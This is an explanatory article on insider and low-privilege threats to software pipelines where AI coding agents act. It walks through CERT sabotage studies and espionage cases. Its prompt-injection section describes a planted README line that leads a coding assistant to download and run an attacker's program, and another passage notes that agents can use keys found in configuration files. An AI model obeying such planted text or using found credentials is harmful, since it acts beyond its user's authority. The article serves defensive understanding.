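# Insider and low-privilege threats to AI-assisted engineering pipelines

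## What are insider and low-privilege threats, and where do AI agents come in?

An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access to an organisation will use that access in a way that harms it. In software engineering, the most important access is to the engineering pipeline, the steps that turn a request or idea into running software or a trained model. These steps include tickets (written requests for work), code, review, tests, builds and release. A related threat comes from low-privilege actors, who can add or edit some content in the pipeline but cannot directly release code, change production systems or read secrets. Some are insiders, such as interns, while others are strangers who have only filed a bug report with a public project.

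AI agents now do much of the work in these pipelines. These agents are language models that can use tools, for example to edit files, run commands or open pull requests (proposed changes awaiting approval). They read a lot of what low-privilege people write, and they often act with a more senior person's access.

### Who counts as an insider

Official definitions of an insider are based on access, not intent. *Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources, which includes a repair worker with a badge. In an engineering organisation, insiders are the current and former employees, contractors and partners who have or had authorised access.

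Until May 2023, NPSA, the UK's technical authority for personnel security, used "insider" only for people who exploit their legitimate access for unauthorised purposes, or intend to. It dropped the requirement of intent partly because its research showed that people with no bad purpose also cause harm, and partly because the old definition left no name for the wider group that includes the few who do harm. NPSA now calls everyone with access an insider, and uses "insider threat" for those who intend to cause harm or are likely to. US definitions don't require intent either. The *insider threat* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, covers access that someone uses "wittingly or unwittingly" to do harm, and the definition from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) includes both malicious and unintentional acts.

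*AI Insider Risk*, an article for security practitioners and AI experts, instead describes a human insider as someone who "betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". That is closer to what most people mean by the word, but the access test is easier to apply to an engineering pipeline because the first evidence of trouble is usually a change rather than a motive. A reviewer who finds a missing permission check can see who submitted the change and what it does. Finding out whether the omission was deliberate may take an investigation, which may fail.

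Some writers now extend the term "insider" to software. McDaniel (2026), in *AI Insider Threat*, a post for the security vendor GitGuardian, argues that an AI agent with trusted access is an insider by the official definitions. This is not literally true, since the CISA and NPSA definitions both use the words "any person", but the analogy has some force because an agent does hold access and can do damage without malice. Official guidance barely addresses the question. CISA revised its guide to insider threats on 9 September 2026, and according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA updates insider threat guide*, the new material on AI deals with its use to manipulate or deceive people. Keeping "insider" for people has the practical advantage of leaving room to ask which person caused an agent to act.

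Security teams usually classify insider incidents by how the insider came to cause harm. A malicious insider does harm on purpose, for money, revenge or someone else's benefit. A negligent insider knows the rules but ignores them. CISA distinguishes negligence from accidents, such as sending a confidential document to a mistyped address. A compromised insider is someone whose account an outsider has taken over, often through a phishing email. CISA also describes collusion, in which an outsider, often a criminal group, recruits an insider.

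Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) analysed 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations and attributed 53% to negligence, 27% to malicious insiders and 20% to stolen credentials. The work was sponsored by DTEX, which sells insider-risk software. Every organisation in the sample had already suffered at least one material incident, so the figures do not show how common insider incidents are among employers in general. The study could also count only incidents that had been discovered, under the cause someone had assigned to them, so sabotage successfully passed off as a mistake would be counted as negligence.

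### What different people can do

Privilege is the set of actions that a person's or program's accounts permit. An outside contributor to an open-source project can usually open a ticket, comment on other people's tickets and propose a change from their own copy of the code, but a maintainer has to accept the change before it enters the project. An intern at a company has more access. Interns can typically read internal code and documents, edit wiki pages and tickets, and save work to the company's repository (the shared store of a project's code and its history), though a colleague has to approve a change before it joins the main version. A system administrator can create accounts, alter servers and restore or delete backups, and may control the logs that record these actions.

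Job titles are only a rough guide to privilege. An intern who is given a deployment key for a summer project and keeps it afterward has more power over production than many senior engineers. People with low privilege can also have wide influence, since many people and programs read an internal wiki page that any employee can edit.

That second point matters more once agents are among the readers. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, separates the insider or developer, who has direct access to an agent's configuration and secrets, from what it calls a malicious content provider, who controls some of the data an agent will read and may never use the agent. In an engineering organisation, that data is shared content, meaning text or data that many people can edit and agents read, such as wikis, tickets, comments, repository files and agent memory (notes that an agent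 stores for later sessions).

### Theft and manipulation

Security specialists classify harm to information as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Theft of source code or a customer list is a loss of confidentiality. Manipulation is a loss of integrity because the code, data or configuration is no longer what its owners think it is. A loss of availability means that a system stops working, and it may well result from an earlier loss of integrity, as when altered code crashes a server.

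Theft and manipulation call for different defences. A thief has to get data out by email, upload or portable drive, and an employer can monitor those routes. A manipulator submits a harmful change the same way everyone submits ordinary work, and it can stay in the product until someone looks at it closely. People with little access are often better placed to manipulate than to steal, because stealing a secret requires being able to read it, while corrupting a product may only require proposing a change that someone else accepts.

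Manipulation is also easier to deny. CISA's account of sabotage includes both deleting code and deliberately failing to follow maintenance or IT procedures, and the second looks the same as carelessness from the outside.

### One change, from ticket to release

Suppose a customer complains that an invoicing program leaves out the last day of every month. A support worker copies the complaint into a ticket, and two colleagues add comments. None of the three workers can change the code.

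A developer assigns the ticket to a coding agent, which *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines as a language model running in a loop with access to tools. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the task to the model. If the model's reply includes a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool, in some configurations only after asking the user, and adds the result to the text it sends to the model in the next round. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as complete. In the invoice case, the agent first reads the ticket and its comments, through either the developer's account or its own. The harness also loads guidance files, which hold standing notes on a project's commands and conventions. Teams usually keep these files in the repository, so anyone who can get a change accepted there can alter what the agent reads at the start of every task.

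Next the agent searches the code, edits the faulty date calculation and runs the tests. These commands run with the developer's login on the developer's own laptop, but on a hosted service they typically run in an isolated machine with a temporary key for that repository. An agent can sometimes do more than its own account nominally allows because, as McDaniel points out, it can also use keys it finds in configuration files, logs and open command-line sessions, and so act as someone else. Robbes and colleagues describe levels of supervision that range from a developer approving each action to a harness that accepts every tool call automatically.

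The agent then saves its work as a commit (a recorded set of edits) and opens a pull request. The commit may name the developer as author and the agent as co-author, or it may name the agent's own account. It may also not mention the agent at all, since a setting can turn off this attribution. The pull request triggers a build server, which uses its own credentials to compile the proposed code and run the tests again. At many companies, a reviewing agent now reads the edits and the description and posts comments from a service account. A human reviewer approves the change under their own name.

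After that, the build server fetches outside software libraries, packages the program, signs it and sends it to production, using release keys that developers in a well-run company do not hold. An agent may watch the release and reverse it if errors rise, which requires production access. A trained model follows much the same route, with datasets and training settings replacing much of the code. By the end, the invoice fix has used the powers of the developer, the reviewer, the build server and the release system, although the text that started it came from a support worker who has none of these powers.

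### How much of the work agents do

The largest count comes from *Octoverse* (2026), the annual activity report of GitHub, the biggest code-hosting platform. More than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March (EconoTimes, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests*, 2026). Agents started 110 million pull requests that month, about six times as many as in March. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, adds that GitHub counts only the agents it can detect and treats the figure as a minimum. The figure measures who started a pull request, not the share of lines that agents wrote or the quality of the code.

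Other measures are lower. Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents, found public signs of an agent on 17.8% of the 1,990 recent public pull requests it sampled, in data as of 1 December 2026. The two results are compatible because Amplifying could see only public projects and visible signs of agents, while GitHub has its own platform data and generally includes private repositories in its activity totals. Robbes and colleagues counted projects instead of pull requests, and estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by 21 February 2026. Google's figure is higher. Its chief executive said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

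People still check most of this work, but often without fully understanding it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged into the main version. Yet 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far the effects of a change might spread. Nearly half (47%) said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those same agents wrote. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells automated code review, so it benefits if human reviewers appear overloaded. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides firmer evidence on the burden on reviewers. It uses 300 million work events from 718 firms to compare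 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Agents raised coding productivity, but review took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision.

Responsibility for agent-written code is also unsettled. Kerner asked respondents who is responsible for the result when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. The person who requested the change was named by 48%, and the person who approved it by 14%.

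### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text placed in material that an AI system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction. An attacker can type the text to the system directly, or plant it in a web page, document or code repository and wait for an agent to retrieve it, which is called indirect injection. The technique works because the model receives the user's request and the retrieved material as one body of text, with no dependable barrier between instructions and reference material. Dehghantanha describes a user who asks a coding assistant to find popular projects and set one up. An attacker has added a line addressed to AI systems to one project's introductory file, and the assistant downloads and runs the attacker's program. The user did nothing unusual, and the attacker needed no account on the user's machine. Filtering such text or marking it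 off from genuine instructions helps, but Dehghantanha considers these defences not yet reliable, so operators should assume that an agent may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

In the confused deputy problem, someone who lacks the authority to do something gets a program with that authority to act for them. The problem predates AI agents and can arise without any AI. The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics, and that directory also held the billing records. When one user named the billing file as the destination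 for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the bills. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from both the user and the operators but no way to specify which applied to each file. A list of forbidden names would not have solved this, since the directory held other sensitive files and some people had good reason to write there. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a resource and authorises its use. The user would have had to supply a token for the output file, and had none for the billing records.

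A coding agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, but it has more sources of authority and can take a far wider range of actions. The support worker who wrote the invoice ticket cannot run commands on the developer's laptop, but the agent that reads the ticket can. The user at Tymshare could redirect one output file, while the text of a ticket can affect which files an agent edits, which commands it runs and which keys it uses to run them.

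## What do recorded cases of software sabotage by insiders show?

Insiders altered software to harm their employers long before engineering pipelines included AI agents. Much of the systematic evidence comes from CERT, a security programme within the SEI, which began studying cases with the US Secret Service in 2002. Most of the damage in its files was obvious. Insiders deleted data, locked colleagues out or crashed servers, often after losing a job. A handful changed one or two lines of code, and some of those changes went unnoticed for months or years. These cases are the closest to the problem of harmful changes that look like routine work, but they are also the ones on which CERT's files contain the least evidence.

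### The 2005 sabotage study

*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents between 1996 and 2002 in US critical infrastructure, which includes banking, telecommunications and government. It covered only insiders whose main goal was to sabotage the organisation or harm a particular person, and left out those who mainly wanted money or information.

The researchers found their cases in news archives, court databases and the Secret Service's own fraud investigations. For each case, they used investigators' reports, court records and interviews to work backward from the damage to the point where the insider first had the idea. They spoke to people at 25 companies and 39 police or prosecutors' offices, but to only one of the insiders. They then answered several hundred standard questions about each case. The percentages below leave out cases where the answer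 was unknown.

Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of the incidents. A specific event or series of events triggered 92% of them, most often the loss of a job (47%), followed by a dispute with a current or former employer (20%) and a demotion or transfer (13%). Four in five insiders had already worried someone with behaviour ranging from lateness to arguments with coworkers. In 31% of cases, someone else knew something about the plan. One fired network manager told a former coworker that he had hidden ways into the network and would use them to take it down, which he did. The coworker told no one until the researchers held a conference call with the company, when a vice president first heard about the threat.

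Employers had given 57% of the insiders system administrator access on hiring, and another 33% other privileged access. By the time of the attack, however, 59% were former employees or contractors, and only 43% still had authorised access. Many of the others got back in using access that their employers had overlooked. A third of the insiders used another person's username and password, and a fifth used an unauthorised account they had created themselves. Of the 26 employers for which the researchers had the information, 65% had not changed the passwords of shared accounts when someone left.

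People with little access hardly appear in the recorded cases. Two of the insiders were customer service representatives, and 86% held technical jobs. Sabotage by interns and support workers may be undercounted, because a company is more likely to call the police when an administrator wipes a server than when a junior employee corrupts a few records.

Most attacks were discovered through the damage they caused. Someone noticed an irregularity in the data or the system in 63% of the incidents, and a system failure revealed the attack in 42%, with some overlap. People outside the security team, including customers, detected 71% of the incidents. System logs helped to identify the insider in 70% of cases, but people typically read them only after a fault gave them a reason to.

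A few of the 49 insiders tried to disguise their sabotage or blame it on someone else. One respected employee was going to miss his deadlines, so he stopped processes, reformatted disks and cut cables until the servers used to test his project failed. Another quickly repaired a network fault and planted a logic bomb (hidden code that does damage when a date or condition is met) during the repair. He then added a false log entry showing that his supervisor had downloaded it. The bomb never went off, and he used it as evidence that the supervisor had caused the fault.

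### The smallest edits

Cappelli, Caron and colleagues (2008), in *Spotlight On*, searched CERT's database of more than 200 cases for insiders who had used programming techniques, and found 15. Nine had inserted malicious code to cause harm, and six had used logic bombs. Only two of the 15 were programmers by job title. Five were system administrators, and the others were technical managers, students, consultants (one of whom was a software developer), a computer technician and a salesman. The salesman wrote no code. He installed a keystroke logger that an accomplice at a competitor had emailed to him. Fewer than 15 of these insiders, therefore, edited a program to harm its owner.

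The smallest edit in these cases had one of the longest-lasting effects. An IT manager at a state agency wanted to use a certain system function without the security office knowing. He commented out the line of code that notified the office whenever anyone used the function, so that the compiler would skip it, and released the new version into production. He then changed information in the system for more than two years as part of a fraud. The edit caused no crash and gave no user a wrong answer. The security office could have observed only an absence of notices, which it would also have observed if nobody had used the function. Cappelli and colleagues do not explain how the fraud was discovered.

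Another IT manager removed a single line from a program that copied password changes between an organisation's development and production systems. Without that line, the program saved every old and new password to a file in readable form. No one else on the staff knew the program existed, so no colleague could notice the change. The report does not describe how this case was discovered either.

The third small edit shows how a change record can name the wrong person. A programmer added two lines of code to his employer's main product, which handled communication between networks. Once triggered, the lines inserted the letter "i" into the data stream at random, a fault that could easily be mistaken for a bad connection. He submitted them to the version control system from his boss's computer, under his boss's username, and then resigned. The logic bomb went off five months later according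 to Cappelli and colleagues, and more than six months later according to Keeney and colleagues, who describe what is evidently the same case. It disrupted service to customers, which is presumably how the company learned that something was wrong, but neither report explains how anyone traced the fault to those two lines or to him.

One recorded logic bomb was found by chance. A system administrator who feared layoffs hid destructive code inside other scripts on his organisation's servers and set it to run on his next birthday, about six months away. It would have wiped critical data from more than 70 servers. The target appears to have been a database that pharmacists checked for dangerous drug interactions before dispensing medicine. He survived the layoffs a few days later but left the code in place and modified it the following month. A programming error stopped it from running on his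 birthday. He allegedly fixed the error and reset the code to run on his following birthday. A few months before that date, another administrator investigating a system error found the code and disabled it. By then, some version of it had been on the servers for about a year or longer.

Insiders can also spread malicious code through a company's ordinary release process. An administrator who was unhappy with his bonus used his company's standard software distribution system to send out a logic bomb. It deleted 10 billion files and took down nearly 2,000 servers at the main office and 370 at branches.

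Cappelli and colleagues argue that change controls might have caught the edits before release in all 15 cases. Some of the organisations had tools that tracked changes to critical software, but these either let one person release code without anyone else's approval or kept a log that nobody audited. Cappelli and colleagues mainly recommend separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. Their claim about the 15 cases is a judgement made in hindsight. Comparing two versions of the state agency's program would have shown that the line had been commented out, but a reviewer would still have had to ask why. The reviewer might then have approved the change after hearing a plausible answer, such as too many false alarms.

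### How a grievance turns into an attack

CERT also tried to explain how these cases develop. *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) describes MERIT (Management and Education of the Risk of Insider Threat), a model based on the 30 of the 49 sabotage cases that had enough detail. MERIT is a system dynamics model, a diagram of factors that raise or lower one another over time, sometimes in loops.

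The path to sabotage starts when a person comes to expect something at work, such as control over a computer system or freedom from petty rules. Each time the employer goes along with this, the expectation grows. Then a "precipitating event", such as a missed promotion or a new supervisor who enforces the rules, takes the freedom or recognition away. The person becomes disgruntled and starts to behave badly, and the employer responds with a reprimand or a cut in privileges. Such sanctions are supposed to stop the behaviour, but for some people they confirm the grievance and make it worse.

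The insider then makes technical preparations, which may include setting up secret accounts, sabotaging backups or writing a logic bomb. Each hidden way into the system also makes the next step easier to conceal. In one example from the 2005 study, a system administrator who had built a defence manufacturer's network alone resented his shrinking role. He moved the company's manufacturing software onto a single server and intimidated a coworker into handing over the only backup tapes. After the company fired him for abusing colleagues, his logic bomb deleted the last copy of the software. The company put the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

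In the model's other important loop, managers who trust their staff tend to monitor them less, so they discover fewer warning signs, and the lack of warning signs seems to justify the trust. Moore and colleagues call this the trust trap. It can continue until a serious attack makes the problem obvious. In the 30 cases, 87% of the insiders made technical preparations that the organisation failed to detect.

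MERIT is persuasive as an account of how past attacks unfolded, but it has a serious flaw as a way of picking out future attackers, because everyone in the sample was a saboteur. All 30 had unmet expectations and what MERIT calls personal predispositions, and 97% had come to the attention of supervisors or coworkers for worrying behaviour. However, the list of such behaviour includes absence, mood swings, dress code breaches and poor hygiene, and the study has no comparison group of employees who did these things and never attacked anyone.

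Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, one of whom will commit sabotage. Suppose worrying behaviour appears in 80% of saboteurs, the proportion in the 2005 study, and in 10% of everyone else. About 1,000 harmless people would then show the sign, and the chance that any one person who shows it is the saboteur would be less than one in a thousand. The sign carries little information because the base rate (how common the thing sought is among everything examined) is so low.

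Moore and colleagues write that findings from comparing cases in this way cannot be generalised with any confidence, and that their countermeasures rest on expert opinion because the case files rarely showed what would have worked. Employers can most safely use the technical part of the model, because they can check for unknown accounts or untested backups without guessing at anyone's state of mind. The weeks around a demotion or dismissal are a sensible time for these checks.

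### The Davis Lu case

A recent prosecution follows the same pattern. Davis Lu had worked as a software developer at Eaton, a multinational power management company, since 2007. A reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and system access. He worried that Eaton would no longer want to employ him and began to sabotage its network, according to *Man found guilty of planting infinite loop logic bomb on ex-employer's system* (Cluley, 2025).

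One part of Lu's code kept starting new threads (separate strands of work inside a program) without ending them, until the server hung or crashed. Another deleted coworkers' profile files. A third, which he named "IsDLEnabledinAD", checked whether his account was still active in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's user accounts, and would lock out everyone else if it was not. This kill switch went off on 9 September 2019 and affected thousands of users around the world. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* links the trigger to the company placing Lu on leave and asking for his laptop. The local prosecutors' announcement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, gives his termination as the trigger. The first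 version seems more likely, since both give October 2019 as the end of his employment, after the kill switch went off.

Eaton's investigation had started five weeks earlier, again after a failure. The indictment, as summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Software developer charged with damaging the computer system of a Cleveland company*, describes a disruption on about 4 August that crashed production servers. Engineers trying to fix the crashes found unauthorised code, according to PC Gamer's *Coder faces 10 years' jailtime for creating a 'kill switch'*, which draws on a court filing. The code was running under Lu's user ID and came from a development server in Kentucky that only he could access. The same server held the kill switch. None of these accounts gives the date the kill switch was first found, so it is unclear whether the company had a chance to disable it.

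Lu admitted to investigators on 7 October 2019 that he had created the code, but pleaded not guilty. A jury convicted him in March 2025. In July, *Coder Who Claimed Evidence 'Ambush' Can't Get New Trial* (Salvatore, 2025) reported that a federal judge had refused a new trial to a defendant who is evidently Lu. On 21 August the court sentenced him to four years in prison. His employer lost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

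Lu's case fits MERIT closely, including his loss of status, his technical preparation and the trigger tied to his departure. But it is weak evidence that sabotage usually follows this pattern, because Lu was very easy to identify. He put his initials in the name of the code, ran it under his own account and kept it on a server that only he could use. A developer with the same skills who slowed the servers slightly, through an ordinary-looking mistake in shared code, might never have been charged.

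### Who gets into the files

Within days of the 2005 study, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected in a blog post, *Insider Threats* (2005), that the researchers were "only looking at attacks that were noticed". He was not impressed that most of the attackers had been caught, since people who are never caught do not end up in such a study. He added that a disrupted network is much easier to notice than a theft, and that a study of attacks on information systems would naturally find revenge to be the main motive. He guessed that embezzlement was much more common. A reader compared the study to a wartime survey of bullet holes in returning bombers, which left out the planes that had been shot down.

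Part of the criticism is unfair. Keeney and colleagues excluded crimes for profit on purpose and covered some of them in a separate report on banking. They also warned that their cases might not be representative, and that this limits how far the findings generalise. But the reason they gave was that organisations may be reluctant to report incidents, even to the police. Schneier's point is about incidents that organisations do not know about and so cannot report.

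A harmful change reached CERT's files only if someone noticed its effect and concluded that it was deliberate, and usually only if the organisation then involved the police or a court. The files therefore miss some of the quieter cases. Edits that look like mistakes are especially likely to be missing, since a developer can simply fix the bug and move on. The same selection explains some of the study's more striking figures. For example, prosecutors charged 90% of the insiders, but the researchers had found many of them through court and police files.

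*Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and colleagues, 2009), a later CERT report, gives some idea of what the sabotage study left out. It analysed 190 US cases from 1996 to 2007 and classed 80 as sabotage and 77 as theft or modification of information for financial gain, with a few counted as both. The two groups differ in almost every respect.

| | Sabotage (80 cases) | Theft or modification for financial gain (77 cases) |
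|---|---|---|
| Typical insider | Former employee in a highly technical job | Current employee in a lower-level, non-technical job |
| Used their own username and password | 30% | 85% |
| Had authorised access at the time | A minority | About 75% |
| Time of day | Mostly outside working hours | 95% in working hours |
| Used technically sophisticated methods | 35% | 16% |
| Usual way it came to light | System failure or irregularity | Odd data, or a tip from a customer, coworker or auditor |

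The second group's activity looked far more like routine work. Its members were mostly clerks and data-entry staff who used ordinary commands under their own names during the day. About a third of the incidents lasted more than a year. Network monitoring caught one of the 77 insiders. Only two made any technical preparations, and one of those switched off an automatic notice to security staff, so he was probably the state manager who commented out the line. The best-documented case of a small, inconspicuous edit to a program is therefore a fraud case, which the 2005 study's rules would have excluded.

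The comparison is also limited because the second group mixes people who stole data with people who altered it, and most of the alterations were to records rather than code. The guide's figures can't establish how common either kind of crime is, since the cases came through similar channels. But the figures do weaken the idea, easily drawn from the 2005 study, that a harmful insider is typically an angry administrator who is leaving the job.

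The recorded cases also suggest that some insiders who quietly manipulate systems are never found. A payroll manager in the second group added her husband to the payroll every week, issued him a cheque and immediately removed him. She took more than $300,000, and an accountant noticed the unauthorised cheques only about a year after she had left. If discovery can take that long and depend on one attentive person, other schemes have probably never been discovered. Stolen money is missing from accounts that somebody will eventually try to balance, but a weakened security check in a program may leave no comparable trace. Counterintelligence files are a better source than police files on insiders who intend to stay hidden.

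## What does counterintelligence teach about insiders who stay hidden?

Counterintelligence is the work of finding and stopping foreign spies, including those who spy on their own employer. A spy who means to keep supplying secrets has to go on looking like a good employee, sometimes for decades, unlike most insiders in CERT's cases, such as a saboteur who can wipe a server and leave the same night. Counterintelligence cases, like CERT's, include only people who were caught, but some stayed hidden for so long that investigators could later work out what colleagues had noticed at the time and why nothing came of it.

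### Ana Montes and the doubts that lapsed

Ana Montes was the leading Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency and spied for Cuba throughout her 16 years there. The fullest public account is the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), which draws on more than 250,000 pages of documents, 78 interviews with officials and transcripts of Montes's debriefings. Much of the review is redacted.

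In 1984 Montes was a paralegal at the Justice Department and a graduate student, and she was angry about US support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. A fellow student who secretly worked for the Cubans introduced her to one of their intelligence officers. She immediately agreed to help and made a clandestine trip to Cuba in March 1985. She was already a trained agent when she joined the DIA that September. She knew that the DIA, unlike the CIA and the National Security Agency, did not give applicants polygraph (lie detector) tests.

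Doubts about Montes arose within a year. Her background investigation, completed in June 1986, raised questions about false statements and her trustworthiness, and one official had suggested that her opposition to US policy on Nicaragua made her disloyal. She replied that a citizen was entitled to disagree with the government. Officials considered whether the personnel office should review her for dismissal. Security staff, personnel staff and lawyers exchanged informal notes but could not agree whether this was a security or a personnel problem. Nobody took formal action, and the agency confirmed her access to highly classified material. Montes learned from the investigation to stop voicing her political opinions at work.

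A routine reinvestigation in 1991 went much the same way. Montes admitted that she had misreported something about her past when she applied. The official reviewing her case noted her willingness to "twist the truth" and still had some concern about her honesty, but the deception was six years old by then and the agency renewed her access. A few months later she used privacy law to request her security file. The DIA released all the investigative material in it, and she photographed the reports for the Cubans.

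The most specific warning came in April 1996, when a coworker reported Montes to DIA security. On 24 February, Cuban fighter jets had shot down two small planes flown by Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group. The day before, Montes had arranged for US officials to debrief a delegation from a Washington think tank that had just visited Cuba. The day after the shootdown, a representative of the think tank told the press that the US government shared the blame. The coworker suspected that Cuban intelligence had orchestrated these events with Montes's help to sway American opinion. He had also heard that she took a phone call during the crisis, became agitated and left the Pentagon early.

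A DIA investigator interviewed her in November, seven months later. Her answers were satisfactory and other officials confirmed them, so he could not substantiate the report. Another routine reinvestigation ended in March 1997 with no concerns noted.

The coworker had accused Montes of manipulation, which is very hard to confirm by checking facts. The investigator could establish that a meeting had taken place and who had arranged it. But arranging meetings about Cuba was a normal part of a Cuba analyst's job, so the investigator couldn't infer her motive from those facts.

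### What finally exposed her

Montes left little for routine security checks to find. She never took classified documents out of the building, partly because guards searched bags at random. Instead she memorised what she read, wrote it down elsewhere and met her handlers in Washington restaurants every two or three weeks. She assumed the DIA could trace her activity on its computers, so she searched only for material she could justify as part of her job. Her supervisors consistently rated her highly, and she received one of the intelligence community's highest awards.

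By 1998 the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent inside the US government, a search that eventually led to Montes. Early opinion was that the agent probably worked at the CIA. Investigators had partial information about a trip the agent had made to the US naval base at Guantanamo, but the military routinely destroyed the relevant travel records after six months. The public version of the review omits most of the other clues. When FBI agents confronted Montes, they told her that information from a senior Cuban intelligence official implicated her, although interviewers sometimes say such things to draw a confession.

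In 2000 Scott Carmichael, the DIA investigator who had interviewed Ana Montes in 1996, learned about the FBI's search for a spy. According to the Lexington Institute's *“True Believer” Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*, a review of Carmichael's 2007 book, he gradually found that she fitted the FBI's profile. He and his colleagues took their evidence to the FBI that October. They had no standard procedure for referring a suspect and relied on informal contacts at first, which the Office of Inspector General thought might have caused delay. Once the FBI was persuaded, the two agencies worked together closely, staging diversions at Montes's office so that agents could search her bag. There they found the codes she used to communicate with Cuba.

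The FBI wanted to watch her longer in case she led them to other agents. But after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the DIA was about to assign her to a team with access to information about possible bombing targets in Afghanistan. The DIA's director demanded that the FBI act, according to Stars and Stripes (2022), and the FBI arrested her on 21 September.

One Pentagon counterintelligence official told the reviewers of the Montes case that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky". That is largely true, but the 1996 report did help. It proved nothing by itself, but because of it, someone at the DIA already had a name in mind when better evidence arrived from another source. Peter Lapp, an FBI agent who worked on the case, says in Spyscape's *The Queen of Cuba, Part 1* that in a perfect world Montes should have been detected far earlier, but that whether she could have been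 is a separate question.

Some early warnings did not deserve attention. A DIA official once received a warning about Montes that appeared to come from the FBI. A DIA agent traced it to an employee on loan to the bureau who simply disliked her. The FBI was not investigating her at the time. Montes was in fact a spy, but an agency that acted on every such remark would mostly investigate people whose colleagues disliked them.

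### What she passed, and what she may have slanted

There is good evidence that Montes passed secrets. She pleaded guilty in 2002 to conspiracy to commit espionage. The FBI stated in a court affidavit that she had warned Cuba about the arrival of a US agent, and according to a message recovered from her laptop, the Cubans had been waiting for him. She also told them when US intelligence had spotted particular weapons in Cuba, and gave them details of a 1996 war game. The evidence for other claims is weaker. The political scientist Kilroy, a former Army intelligence officer, notes that she visited a Salvadoran army base weeks before guerrillas attacked it. Many believe she gave the Cubans information about the base's defences, but she never admitted this.

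It is much less clear whether Montes also slanted her assessments for the rest of the government. After her arrest, officials reread some of her hundreds of reports to check for disinformation, according to The Washington Times (2003). Agency officials had for years described the DIA's work on Cuba as biased toward treating Havana as harmless. The Lexington Institute review summarises two examples from Brian Latell, formerly the CIA's top Latin America analyst. Montes accepted Cuba's explanation that it had convicted senior officers in 1989 for drug trafficking, while Latell saw a purge of political rivals. In 1993 she argued that the Cuban military wanted closer relations with the United States, contrary to the evidence available at the time.

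Montes told her debriefers that she tried hard not to write anything she could not support with available intelligence. A convicted spy's word is poor evidence, but there are other reasons to doubt that she skewed her analysis. She worked on a well-known 1998 Pentagon report that called the Cuban threat "negligible". The government had not replaced that assessment by the time of the Lexington review, although a harsher one would have suited the Bush administration. In 2005, with Montes in prison, US intelligence agencies also softened their view of whether Cuba had a biological weapons programme. If she had skewed the analysis, her successors had the opportunity and some political encouragement to correct it.

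The Center for Free Cuba's *Ana Belen Montes was released from federal prison tonight* draws the opposite conclusion. The group, which campaigns against the Cuban government, argues that Montes and her handlers ran an influence operation so effective that policymakers kept repeating her analysis long after her arrest. That is possible but almost impossible to test, since people also keep repeating correct assessments.

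Montes believed that Cuba was no threat to the United States, so she could have served Cuba's interests without writing anything she thought was false. Her rule about supporting every statement would not have prevented a slant, because an analyst also chooses which true facts to include or emphasise and which questions to leave alone. Public evidence establishes the theft, but the slanting remains a reasonable suspicion. The government's full damage assessment, which is classified, may contain better evidence.

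### Robert Hanssen and the wrong suspect

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spent most of his career in counterintelligence, spied for Moscow in three periods between 1979 and 2001. He handed over more than 6,000 pages of classified documents and identified three Russians who were working for the United States, two of whom were executed.

Hanssen used the FBI's records to check whether he was in danger. His job gave him complete access to the Automated Case System, the bureau's electronic case files. *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* (Band, Cappelli and colleagues, 2006) reports that he often searched it for his own name and for the places where he left packages for his handlers. The system logged every search, including the words he typed, but nobody reviewed the logs until the FBI suspected him. Agents in charge of very sensitive cases could have restricted access to their files,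 but few did, because the security features were too complicated.

He also had explanations ready. When colleagues found password-cracking software on his computer, he said he had needed an administrator's password to install a colour printer. When they caught him probing his supervisor's computer, he said he was demonstrating weaknesses in the FBI's security. He faced no consequences in either case. He also broke into a senior official's files and then reported the break-in himself, as if it had been a public service. Each explanation was plausible on its own and could have come from a helpful but overly curious employee.

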